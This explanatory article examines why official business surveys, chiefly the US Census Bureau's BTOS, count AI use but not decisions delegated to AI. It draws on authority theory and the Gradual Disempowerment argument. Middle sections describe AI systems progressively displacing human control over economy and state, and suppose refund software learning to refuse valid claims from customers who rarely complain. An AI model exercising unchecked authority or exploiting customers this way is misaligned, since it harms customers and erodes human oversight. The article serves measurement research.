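# Why official statistics count AI use but not the decisions handed to AI

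## What delegated decision authority is

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has delegated decision authority when it makes decisions on an organisation's behalf that take effect unless a person steps in. For example, an online shop has delegated authority if its software refuses a customer a refund and the refusal stands. Statistical agencies in the United States and the European Union now regularly ask businesses whether they use AI and what they use it for. In their main questionnaires, they do not ask how many decisions a business leaves to AI or who can overrule those decisions. Some researchers want a count of the decisions left to AI because they fear that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and the state.

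### Official statistics and the questions behind them

Official statistics are figures that a government statistical agency produces under legal rules on quality, confidentiality and independence. The United States Census Bureau describes itself in Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026) as the largest statistical agency in the federal government. In the European Union, national statistical offices collect most of the data and Eurostat, the Union's statistical office, publishes them in comparable form. Agencies also grade their own statistics; the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics, for example, labels the results of its voluntary business survey "official statistics in development" and advises caution in using them, according to ABC Money's *ONS survey finds firms increasingly worried about cyber attacks, AI and energy*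 (2026).

Most of what follows concerns the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a voluntary survey of American businesses that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The sample has about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each business reports once every 12 weeks for a year, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Federal law requires the Bureau to keep the answers confidential and use them only for statistics.

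A survey question yields a statistic only if it specifies whom the answer describes and for what period, and only if the respondent can answer it. The main AI question in the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) is whether "this business" used AI in any of its business functions between two printed dates. "This business", the unit being measured, means the whole company, including all its domestic locations, subsidiaries and divisions. A different unit gives a different number from the same answers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but the figure rises to 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employees.

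The two printed dates mark the reference period, which is two weeks for the main question and six months for the more detailed ones. A firm that tried AI once in March and then dropped it would therefore answer "no" to the main question in June but could still answer "yes" to the others.

The Bureau accepts estimates and lets businesses tick "Do not know", and many do so even when asked only whether they use AI. In answers collected from 19 October to 1 November 2026, 24.2% of businesses reported using AI, 61.9% said they did not, and 13.9% did not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The "Do not know" share was 9.6% one round earlier. The Bureau had just replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, under a presidential order, though the data do not show that the new name caused the rise.

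### Two firms that both answer yes

Alder and Birch are two invented companies. Alder is an accounting practice whose staff use AI to draft emails to clients, which they read, correct and send. Birch is an online shoe shop whose AI system grants or refuses each refund request without anyone checking.

Both firms use AI, so both answer "yes" to the Bureau's main question. Apart from survey weights, they add the same amount to the AI use rate, which is the share of businesses that report using AI for any purpose in a stated period.

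Birch has also automated a task, if a clerk used to handle the refunds. Task automation means that AI does work an employee used to do, whether or not that work includes deciding anything. Alder would automate a task too if it had software type up the client meetings that a secretary once typed up, but no decision would change hands. If Birch had never employed a refund clerk and had paid everyone who asked, installing software that refuses some of them would have given AI a power over its customers without replacing any employee's task.

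Suppose Birch keeps its clerk. The software recommends "refuse", and the clerk reads the request and confirms or changes the recommendation before the customer gets an answer. This is human review, in which a person checks an AI decision or recommendation before it takes effect and has the power to change it. A manager who goes through last week's refusals on Monday can correct them, but this is not human review because the customers have already had their answer. A clerk who sees every refusal in time but cannot change it is not doing human review either.

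Birch as first described, with nobody checking the software's answers, is an example of delegated decision authority. The owner can still step in, and a customer who complains may get the money after all, but if nobody does anything, the software's answer stands as the shop's decision.

The line between following a recommendation and letting AI decide looks clean in these examples. It blurs once the clerk gets busy.

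### Formal and real authority

Economists had terms for that problem long before anyone let software decide refunds. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. At every level of a company, one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. In their example, shareholders have limited control over the board, the board may be influenced by top executives, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

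Information is what drives the two apart. In their model a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. With some probability *p* the boss learns enough to judge, and with probability *q* the subordinate does. A boss who knows the projects picks the one she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposes. A boss who does not know them could still pick for herself, but at least one of the projects would be very bad for her, so she does better to approve whatever an informed subordinate suggests. Write *B* for the value of her best project and *a* for the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her expected payoff (in simpler letters than the original) is then

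*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qaB* − the cost of finding out.

The middle term covers the cases in which the boss rubber-stamps the subordinate's choice. The subordinate has real authority in these cases, a share (1 − *p*)*q* of the total, although the boss keeps the formal right to say no in all of them.

Suppose Birch's clerk is the boss in the model, with invented numbers. Several hundred refund requests arrive each day, and she has time to understand one in ten, so *p* is 0.1. The software has an answer ready for 95% of them, so *q* is 0.95. The clerk settles 10% of the requests and the software settles 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, though every refund that goes out still has her approval. In the remaining cases neither knows enough, and in the model nothing happens.

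Her record of overruling the software would not reveal this either. Suppose that when she does understand a case, she agrees with the software 92% of the time. She then overturns 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.08 of all cases, or about 8 in every 1,000. A second clerk, who has time to understand 80% of the requests and agrees with a better system 99% of the time, also overturns about 8 in 1,000, even though she decides most of her shop's refunds and the first clerk decides very few.

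In the model, the boss chooses how much to check, and she checks until the burden of a little more effort equals the gain from it, which is (1 − *aq*)*B*. With *q* at 0.95, that gain is a little over half of *B* when the software's choice is worth half as much to her as her own. When the software's choice is worth 92% as much, the gain falls to about an eighth of *B*. So the more reliable the proposals, the less she gains by checking them, and a clerk who checks them less is being sensible rather than lazy. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common at a refund desk.

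They also describe a looser arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss may review the result afterwards and reverse it if the mistake costs more than the reversal. If undoing a refund decision costs Birch's owner $20 in staff time and goodwill, he will let a $10 error stand and correct a $150 one. Most delegated decision authority in practice probably works this way, which is why the definition includes the words "unless a person steps in".

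Birch's owner keeps formal authority, because no contract or law gives the software a right to decide and he can switch it off at any time. He has handed over real authority, and the software's answer stands by default. The overloaded clerk's shop is harder to classify. It officially has human review, so it falls outside the definition of delegated decision authority, yet its software controls nearly as many refunds as Birch's does. Anyone counting delegated decisions has to decide whether to include cases like hers.

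Part of the theory does not apply to machines. The subordinate in the 1997 model is a person with private interests, and one reason to give him formal authority is that he will then work harder to find good projects. Software does not work harder when given authority, so a firm that delegates to AI must have other reasons, such as speed or cost. The argument about information can still apply, because it requires only that whoever proposes a project knows more, or reads faster, than whoever approves it.

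*From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026), a working paper on how firms organise work around AI, applies the same distinction to the workplace. It opens with two manufacturers that buy similar AI tools. In one, supervisors decide whether to act on the AI's recommendations and frontline workers receive instructions; in the other, the workers themselves may act on a recommendation or override it. The two manufacturers differ in which people decide, whereas Alder and Birch differ in whether a person decides at all. The paper also oddly links the AI's better information to formal authority and the worker's feel for the situation to real authority. In the 1997 model, real authority comes from information, so a well-informed AI would gain real authority, which organisation charts don't record. Of the 120 studies the paper reviews, 87 deal with workers' wellbeing and the social side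 of work, and only 14 with who holds decision authority.

### "Decision-making" in the definition, but not in the questions

The Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) gives the BTOS definition of AI as computer systems and software able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, "such as decision-making, visual perception, speech recognition and language processing". The July 2025 questionnaire keeps this definition in a footnote and also lists "decision making systems" there as a type of AI.

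Thirteen questions on AI follow in that version, which includes a temporary set of extra questions. The Bureau asks about current use and use in the next six months in each of 15 business functions, from customer service to legal compliance. It asks whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do, supplemented one or introduced a new one, and whether AI took over a small, moderate or large number of tasks. It also asks about jobs, training, purchases and the reasons for not using AI. The table below shows how the invented firms might fill in the form, with a third column for Birch if it had kept a clerk to review every refund.

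| The Bureau's question | Alder | Birch | Birch with a reviewing clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the business use AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In which functions? | Communication | Customer service | Customer service |
| What did AI do with employees' tasks? | Supplemented one | Performed one | Performed one, perhaps also supplemented one |
| How many tasks did it take over? | Not shown | A small number | A small number |
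| Who has the final say? | No question | No question | No question |

The form distinguishes Alder from Birch by the labour saved. The second and third columns are almost the same, even though a person settles every refund in one shop and nobody does in the other. If the clerk's employer also ticks "supplemented", that adds little information, because Alder ticks it too. The closest the form has to a place for recording who settles refunds is the 500-character remarks box at the end.

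Published results have the same limit. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a slide deck by Ron Jarmin that draws on the BTOS, reports that about one firm in four (presumably of those that use AI) uses AI to replace worker tasks, and that most of these firms replace only a few. A firm that let AI decide every refund, loan or job application could be among those replacing only a few, since deciding all cases of one kind may be a single task.

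The Bureau's latest proposals do not change this. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Bureau asked to make three AI questions permanent, covering generative AI use, the total number of employees and new employees. The main question's examples are now closer to Birch's case. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that since 19 October 2026 they have included virtual agents for customer service and AI-powered pricing, two kinds of work in which software can easily make the final decision. Whoever fills in the form at Birch would recognise the refund system in these examples and tick "yes".

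## The case for measuring how much authority passes to AI

The fullest argument for finding out who makes the decisions at firms like Birch concerns whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces them in each. This could happen without a leap in AI capability and without machines conspiring, whereas most writing on the dangers of AI describes a sudden loss of control in which machines outmanoeuvre their makers.

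### The argument, step by step

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large systems such as markets and governments mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting in their own interest, bring it to her. She has the money mainly because she can do useful work. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets have supported human trafficking and that states have seized property and revoked rights.

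People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting, and also without intending to, because the systems depend on human work and thought. For over a century, about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies and states that need people to work, buy and pay taxes have to serve them to some extent. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

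Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. AI might eventually do nearly all cognitive work better than people can. Firms would then feel pressure to hand over decisions as well as tasks, including whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would probably lose ground to one that didn't. For example, a company that had a clerk read every refund request would pay more and answer customers later than a rival that let AI decide.

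Once companies and states need people less, people's deliberate methods of influencing them weaken too. A strike has little force if AI can do the work, and a boycott has little force if households have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. AI may also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. Suppose Birch earns more by refusing valid claims from customers who rarely complain. A clerk might object to that, but software that maximises profit would get better at finding those customers. Companies that gain from replacing people can also spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

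In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions while people stay well off through investments, redistribution or a basic income. People might not notice the change because GDP rises and the usual indicators look healthy. In the harsher outcome, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. By then votes, strikes and spending have lost much of their force, and people have stopped learning the skills they would need to take the work back. The paper concludes that the loss of control could be effectively irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

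### What a count would add

Several steps in this argument can be disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for most of their work, that dependence would continue.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss loses little when she stops checking a subordinate whose choices suit her, which raises a different doubt. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also need to argue that results drift away from what people want once people can no longer take the decisions back. They support this with reasoning about incentives, since no society has yet gone through the process. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the same case at a machine-learning conference in *Position*, a position paper, which defends a view rather than reporting an experiment.

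Counting delegated decisions would show whether authority is moving to AI and how fast, which the argument takes for granted, though it would not show whether the drift happens. Kulveit and colleagues write that only a small number of choices have passed to algorithms so far, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individual people still guide most economic activity. That is plausible, but they give no figure, and the main US and EU surveys do not collect one.

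The share of national income that goes to workers is a poor substitute for a direct measure of how much authority passes to AI. Suppose a warehouse company with 200 packers installs software that sets its prices, picks its suppliers and chooses whom to hire, while its managers stay on the payroll doing other work. The wage bill doesn't change, although the software now makes many of the company's decisions. If a law firm replaces its typists with software, its wage bill falls, but the partners still decide everything they decided before.

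### What Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure

*Gradual Disempowerment* lists measures for each of the three systems near its end. The table restates them in simpler words, along with the main point a statistician would still have to settle.

| System | Proposed measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from the shares of labour and capital | How much of a firm's profit comes from its AI |
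| Economy | Fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | What counts as "major", and as "primarily" when a person signs |
| Economy | Amount that AI spends without supervision | How much checking counts as supervision |
| Economy | Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Where to put industries that rely on both |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI mostly created | How to class a draft that a person rewrote |
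| Culture | How common and how deep relationships between people and AI are | How to measure depth |
| Culture | Changes in the way culture passes from person to person | Which changes to look for |
| Culture | Difference between the values AI expresses and those people hold | Whose values to compare |
| Culture | How well AI can change people's cultural beliefs | How far a test result carries over to daily life |
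| State | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it | How much of the complexity has anything to do with AI |
| State | Role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security | What unit a "role" comes in |
| State | How far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Which mechanisms and which outcomes |

The paper gives no definition, threshold or data source for any of these. That is understandable, since its main purpose is to describe a risk, but anyone who wants to measure them would still have to do most of the work.

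Two of the economic measures come close to delegated decision authority. Unsupervised spending is the more concrete, because it is measured in dollars and a company's accounts already record its purchases, though not whether a person approved each one. The fraction of corporate decisions is closer to what the argument needs but much vaguer, because analysts could interpret what AI "primarily" decides in different ways. In the earlier example of the overloaded refund clerk, an analyst who went by her approvals would record no AI decisions, while one who went by effective control would record about 86%.

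The remaining measures don't track how much authority passes to AI. AI's share of GDP and of popular content would show how much it produces, and a test of persuasion would show what it can do. Legislation can become incomprehensible without AI, as tax codes did long ago. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that high figures for AI use could be good news, and the same could be true of some of these measures.

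### Later proposals and what they would count

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, goes furthest towards a formula, though only for culture. He proposes an index of human influence with four parts: the share of popular cultural works that people mainly created, the share of curation decisions that people rather than AI make, how much people deal with each other rather than with AI, and the diversity of what AI produces and promotes. A country's score is the weighted sum

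*w*₁π₁ + *w*₂π₂ + *w*₃π₃ + *w*₄π₄,

where the four π are the parts and the weights *w* add up to 1. Citizens' assemblies would help to set the weights.

The second part would measure actual delegation, since it is based on who chooses what audiences see. But a single score can hide a change in delegation. With equal weights, the index would stay the same if the human share of curation fell from 0.6 to 0.2 while diversity rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Sahoo therefore proposes a regulatory review whenever any one part falls far enough within 12 months. The figures would come from compulsory quarterly reports on AI systems with a wide cultural reach, so statistical agencies would not need to run surveys.

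*I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators closer to the concerns of a business survey. They would track how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people retain, with thresholds for concern. Because "shapes" is broader than "makes", the first indicator would count both Birch and the shop whose clerk reads every refund recommendation. Only the indicator of remaining influence could separate them.

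The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* grew out of the same worry. It collects indicators of AI's influence over important functions of society, along with recent news on gradual disempowerment. Because it relies on existing figures, it can report on delegation only where someone has already measured it.

Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) ran into the same limit in *The Agentic Economy* when they tried to find out how far economic action has spread from people to robots and AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence). They separate three stages, in which a firm uses AI in one business function, integrates it into regular work that people still direct, or delegates to it the preparation, execution, checking or coordination of work while people keep the power to override it. Their indicators are corporate investment in AI ($252.3 billion in 2024), the share of firms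 using AI, industrial robots, data centres' electricity use, and projections of jobs gained and lost.

None of these reaches the third stage. The article "does not directly measure full agentic delegation", and it says data on delegated tasks and human override do not yet exist globally. Its framework instead uses changes in the job market as a proxy for human judgement and oversight. This is a weak substitute, because a forecast of where people will work doesn't show whether they will be able to overrule AI decisions. For AI use, the article relies partly on Eurostat's business figures, so the gap in official statistics carries over into the research that is supposed to fill it.

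### What an index of delegable tasks measures

The most detailed numbers come from Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*. They had two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate all 18,796 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Each task went into one of four levels:

- no meaningful role for an AI agent;
- augmentation, in which a person does the task with AI's help at each step;
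- partial delegation, in which the agent completes substantial steps and a person does at least one essential step or corrects the work before use;
- full delegation, in which the person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

Where the models disagreed, the lower level of delegation counted. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, that reach at least partial delegation. Suppose a refund clerk's job consisted of logging requests (weight 0.5, full delegation), settling disputes (0.3, partial delegation) and calming angry customers at a counter (0.2, no role for AI). The job would score 80%, with 50% at full delegation. When occupations were weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2% of task time worldwide came out as at least partly delegable and 2.5% as fully delegable. In the United States, 51.9% was at least partly delegable.

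These figures measure capability. The models judged what the AI agents of October 2026 could do, regardless of what employers choose or the law allows, and the paper calls the index an upper bound on delegation. If Birch switched off its refund software tomorrow, the American score would stay the same.

Even full delegation on this scale is not quite delegated decision authority, because a person who accepts a result before it takes effect can usually refuse it. The top level therefore covers both Birch and a shop where the owner approves each batch of refunds. A group of people rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers and placed 50 at full delegation, but the models had put 42 of those 50 at partial delegation. According to the paper, the disagreement was almost entirely about whether a person must still check the result.

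The rating also depends on which model does it. Haiku's answers alone would put the world figure at 51.4%, compared with 35.3% for Sonnet's. Telling Sonnet that it was a coding agent with tools raised the share of tasks it rated as at least partly delegable from 37.6% to 56.8% in a sample of 1,500.

The index closely tracks an older measure of exposure, which is how far AI could speed up or otherwise affect a job. Across occupations, it has a correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean the two move in perfect step) with a score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had written down in advance that anything above 0.80 would mean their index added little beyond exposure. They now claim only that it adds the levels and the reasons a task stops short of full delegation, such as a legal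 duty to have a person sign. The index's correlation with observed use of Anthropic's Claude models is lower, at 0.69, but use is no closer to authority than exposure is, since someone who asks a chatbot for advice may well ignore it.

### No draft question

None of these works contains a draft survey question or mentions that its authors offered one to a statistical agency. Kulveit and colleagues do not name an agency that might collect their figures. Gondauri and Batiashvili leave measuring human override to future research.

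Someone may have proposed such a question to a statistical agency even though these papers don't mention it. The Census Bureau invites public comments on its survey plans, as it did in September 2026, and research papers could easily leave out a suggestion made there. Still, the published case for these measures is aimed at other researchers and policymakers in general. This explains at least part of the gap, because an agency can't test or reject a question it has never received.

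A short question in the Bureau's style might be, "Between these two dates, did this business use AI to make any decision that took effect before an employee had approved it?" This specifies the unit and the period, which all the proposals above leave open for businesses. Birch would answer "yes" and Alder "no". But the result would be the share of businesses that delegate at least one decision, whereas Kulveit and colleagues asked for the fraction of major decisions that AI makes. Measuring that would require someone in each business to count those decisions.

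## The case for counting AI use first, as the US Census Bureau has done

Few businesses count their decisions, but most can say whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In the autumn 2026 round described earlier, 86% of respondents answered that question with a yes or a no. The Census Bureau has based its AI questions on facts that businesses can readily report since 2018, and some of the staff who designed the questions have explained how they choose what to ask.

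### What a new question has to satisfy

*Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules the Bureau's Center for Economic Studies applies before it proposes a question. The question must suit the Bureau's mission and its role among federal statistical agencies, and it must fit the structure and goals of the survey that would carry it. The information must also be worth the extra time respondents spend on it.

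They also list practical difficulties. A business may not have the information. Questions about a new technology have to make sense both to firms that use it and to firms that don't, or some will skip them and others will report minor use as no use. Choosing which technology to ask about is also risky. The Center proposed a question about self-checkout lanes for the 2017 Economic Census, when it seemed that every supermarket would soon have them. Amazon then opened shops with no checkout, and some chains removed their self-checkout lanes.

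A question about AI use does well by these standards. It applies equally to a restaurant and a bank, and the person filling in the form can usually answer from memory. A question about who decides would take longer to answer, and the information might be spread across several departments. But the self-checkout episode is weaker evidence against such a question. "Did an employee approve the refund?" means the same whether the software follows fixed rules or runs on a language model, so it might stay useful longer than a question about a particular technology.

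Whether a survey question is worth respondents' time depends partly on who wants the answers. In *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), a request to the office that approves federal surveys, the Census Bureau described AI content as one of the most requested products of its two-weekly business survey, with interest from federal agencies, researchers and the national media. The Bureau added questions about employees' own use of AI because data users wanted to know about adoption and work tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the AI questions in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, and wanted to know how quickly firms were buying AI and whether it made them more productive.

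Demand of this kind is real, but it favours figures that already exist. A journalist can ask for the next release of the AI use rate, but nobody has published a delegation rate to follow up on.

Counting use first also makes sense because the share of firms that delegate decisions to AI cannot be higher than the share that use it (leaving aside firms that use AI without knowing). That upper limit was informative by itself when 4% of firms used AI, but it is much less informative at 24%. Willison calculated from the Bureau's data that, among firms with 250 or more employees, average use over six survey rounds had reached 40.7% by October 2026. Even a low share of firms using AI does not limit how many decisions they delegate, because a few large lenders could hand over millions of loan decisions and hardly change the share of firms that delegate.

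### From ten technologies to one question

The Bureau first collected data on AI use in its 2018 Annual Business Survey of employers, which it runs with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The survey sampled 850,000 firms that year, compared with about 300,000 in most years. The Center worked with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Kristina McElheran to develop three questions about technology in 2017, according to Dinlersoz and colleagues. One covered the use of data in seven business functions, one covered cloud computing, and one covered ten advanced technologies. Researchers later classed five of the ten as AI-related: automated guided vehicles, machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing and voice recognition.

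In the question on data, the answer boxes for each function, such as personnel or marketing, included "none", "up to 50 percent" and "more than 50 percent". The Bureau has therefore already asked hundreds of thousands of firms to estimate a share for each function. It could use similar boxes to ask what share of hiring or pricing decisions AI makes, provided that firms could say what counts as one decision.

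*AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of the five AI-related technologies, or just over 18% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most very large firms reported at least some use. According to ITPro Today's *Census Data Finds Low AI Adoption Rate for Enterprise*, 2.8% of companies used machine learning, compared with 5.9% that used touchscreens. At those rates, a question about who made the final decision would have applied to very few respondents.

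The 2019 survey had a module on automation, which the Center developed with Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and a researcher from the partner agency. It covered AI, robotics, dedicated equipment, specialised software and cloud computing, and firms' reasons for adopting them. The 2021 survey repeated the 2018 questions.

But a yearly survey is slow, and AI was changing quickly. According to Dinlersoz and colleagues, large annual surveys have room for detailed, complex questions but take longer to collect and publish. Short, frequent surveys can follow a fast rise in adoption, but they need fewer and simpler questions, "so some subtleties may be missed". Who makes a decision is the kind of subtlety a short survey can miss, and the Bureau moved its most prominent AI question to the survey with the least room for detail.

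That survey is the BTOS, which had the same 26 questions throughout its first year. In its second year, which began in September 2023, the Bureau divided the content into core questions, which it always asks, and supplements, which it adds temporarily when it urgently needs data on a current issue. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) describes core questions as measures that apply across all non-farm industries and matter throughout the business cycle. The core may also include concepts that could become lasting topics. The Bureau's example is its two AI questions, one about current use and one about use in the next six months.

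The main question at first covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to any business function, so figures from before and after that date are not comparable. The narrow wording also helps to explain why the Bureau reported a lower rate in 2023 (3.8%) than for 2017, when AI was much less capable. The 2018 survey counted any use of the five listed technologies. Dinlersoz and colleagues point out that early voice recognition often relied on rules and statistical methods that few people would now call AI.

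Even a count of AI use depends heavily on the wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* compares the single BTOS question with the EU's business survey, which lists eight specific AI technologies, and suggests that the BTOS may miss a substantial share of the use that the EU's list would pick up. The two BTOS supplements, which listed technologies or business functions, also found higher rates than the main question. These differences support the Bureau's caution about harder questions, since it has not yet settled how to ask the simpler one of whether a firm uses AI.

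### What changed between the two supplements

The Bureau ran its first AI supplement from December 2023 to February 2024, using a form that took about 17 minutes to complete. The Census Bureau (2024) said the supplement was meant to show how widespread AI use was, which types of AI businesses used, and how AI was affecting their employment and organisation.

The 2023 proposal for that supplement, *Proposed Supplement Questions*, began with a list of 18 technologies and applications, including "decision management systems". The Census Bureau's *Draft Core and Supplemental Content (cycle 2)* (February 2025) does not include that option, and neither does the final form of July 2025.

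| Topic | 2023 proposal | February 2025 draft | July 2025 final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of AI | 18 named, including "decision management systems" | Not asked | Not asked |
| Business functions | Not asked | 14, plus "Other" | 15, with no "Other" |
| AI doing employees' tasks | A box to tick | A yes/no question | A box to tick |
| AI helping with employees' tasks | A box to tick | Only whether employees used AI to assist them | A box to tick, and whether employees used AI to assist them |
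| New tasks | Not asked | New tasks for employees | New tasks that no employee did before |
| How much AI took over | Limited, moderate or high automation | Small, moderate or large number of tasks, or "Do not know" | Small, moderate or large number of tasks |
| Effect on total employment | Up, down or unchanged | The same, or "Do not know" | Up, down or unchanged |
| Who approves a decision | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

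In its July 2025 request, the Bureau said it had replaced the old technology list with two questions, one on AI techniques and one on business functions, "to enhance conceptual clarity and response quality". The final form has the question on functions but not the one on techniques, which is also missing from the December 2024 and February drafts. The Bureau does not explain its absence in the request. "Decision making systems" remains only as an example in the footnote that defines AI.

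The loss was smaller than it looks, because the box for decision management systems identified a type of software but not who made the final decision. These systems apply rules or predictions to routine decisions, such as whether to raise a customer's credit limit. Birch, the invented shop where software settles refunds, could have ticked the box, and so could a bank where a loan officer reads every recommendation and often rejects it.

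Combining the question about technologies with the next question in the proposal would not have solved this, because the proposal had no way of linking a technology to what it replaced. The next question let firms say that they used AI "to automate and replace" work done by labour, or to support it. A clinic that used decision software to advise its doctors and a chatbot in place of a receptionist would have ticked both "decision management systems" and "automate and replace". An analyst could easily have concluded that software was making the clinic's medical decisions.

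Other changes between February and July 2025 helped more. The draft had asked separately whether AI did employees' tasks and whether it had created new tasks for employees. The Bureau merged these questions into a single list of boxes, which it said would emphasise the different effects of AI on work. It also redefined a new task as one "not previously done by an employee". This would cover Birch if it had never had a refund clerk and its software had started refusing refunds that the shop used to pay. Under the February wording, Birch would have had to answer no, because no employee had gained a task.

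The Bureau also removed the "Do not know" box from the questions about the number of tasks and about employment. A respondent who doesn't know must now guess or leave the question blank. The published shares may look firmer as a result, but the Bureau learns less about which questions firms struggle to answer. That information would have helped it judge whether firms could answer a harder question.

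The final form followed two rounds of test interviews, the second of which ended on 20 June 2025. The Bureau used the interviews to estimate that the whole questionnaire would take 20 minutes, down from 25 in the draft.

### How close the final form comes to delegation

The survey question that comes closest to counting decisions handed to AI is about tasks. A business that reports AI performing "a task previously done by an employee" may have handed over a decision, or only clerical work. A travel agency that uses AI to transcribe calls, tag photos, format itineraries and file receipts could truthfully report "a large number" of such tasks while its staff still choose every hotel and set every price.

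The question on the 15 business functions covers the right areas but records only whether the firm used AI in each. A firm whose software drafts a cash forecast and one whose software pays suppliers would both answer yes for "finance and accounting". Still, the question's grid already separates hiring from purchasing and customer service, so the Bureau could add a column about approval without needing a new structure.

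Another question is about whether AI took over work from existing software or equipment, and it raises a difficulty that a delegation question would share. Suppose a lender has let a fixed scoring formula accept or reject small loans for 20 years, then replaces it with an AI model. The lender would answer yes. A count of decisions made by AI would jump, but no person would have lost any say over loans, because the formula was already deciding them. Kulveit and colleagues would need to know what the AI had replaced.

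Two further questions relate to delegation but don't measure it. One asks what the business changed in order to use AI, and one answer is "Developed new workflows". A firm would tick that whether it added a human check to its refund process or removed one. The other asks why a business has no plans to use AI, and one answer is "Laws and regulations prevent or restrict use of AI". Only firms that don't expect to use AI see this question. A hospital that uses AI for advice because the law requires a doctor to decide would therefore have no place to report that restriction, even though researchers want to find such limits on delegation.

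The Bureau's questions about generative AI are the furthest from measuring delegation. The Bureau asks whether employees used it "to assist" in work-related tasks and lists nine such tasks, including writing, coding and customer support. This wording implies that a person is in charge of each task.

### What the second supplement found

The Bureau ran the second supplement from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper by Bureau researchers and an academic economist, analyses the answers and reports a use rate of 18% (32% when weighted by employment). About 117,000 businesses responded, but they made up only around 10% of the sample. If firms that use AI were more likely to respond, the true rate would be lower.

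Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions. Sales and marketing were the most common uses, at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. Distribution, production and sourcing were near the bottom. In the largest information, finance and professional services firms, the use rate reached 50% to 60%.

If 18% of American businesses use AI and 45% of those use it for strategy and business development, then about 8% of all American businesses use it in the area where they make their biggest choices. That use might be a manager asking a chatbot to tidy up a business plan, or software picking which market to enter. The figure helps locate the major decisions that Kulveit and colleagues want counted, but it doesn't measure how many of them AI makes.

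Of the firms, 66% used AI only to supplement or enhance what employees did, and 91% used it for this at least some of the time. At most 34% can therefore have replaced any tasks, and 71% of those that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. So no more than about 1.8% of all businesses had replaced more than a small number (0.18 × 0.34 × 0.29). Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

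These are the best reasons to think that delegation was still rare in early 2026, and they have some merit. A firm whose employees use AI only to polish letters has delegated very little. But the 66% figure doesn't measure the share of firms where people still decide. The overloaded refund clerk still has her job and her task, so her employer could honestly report that AI supplemented the task, even though the software effectively decides most cases.

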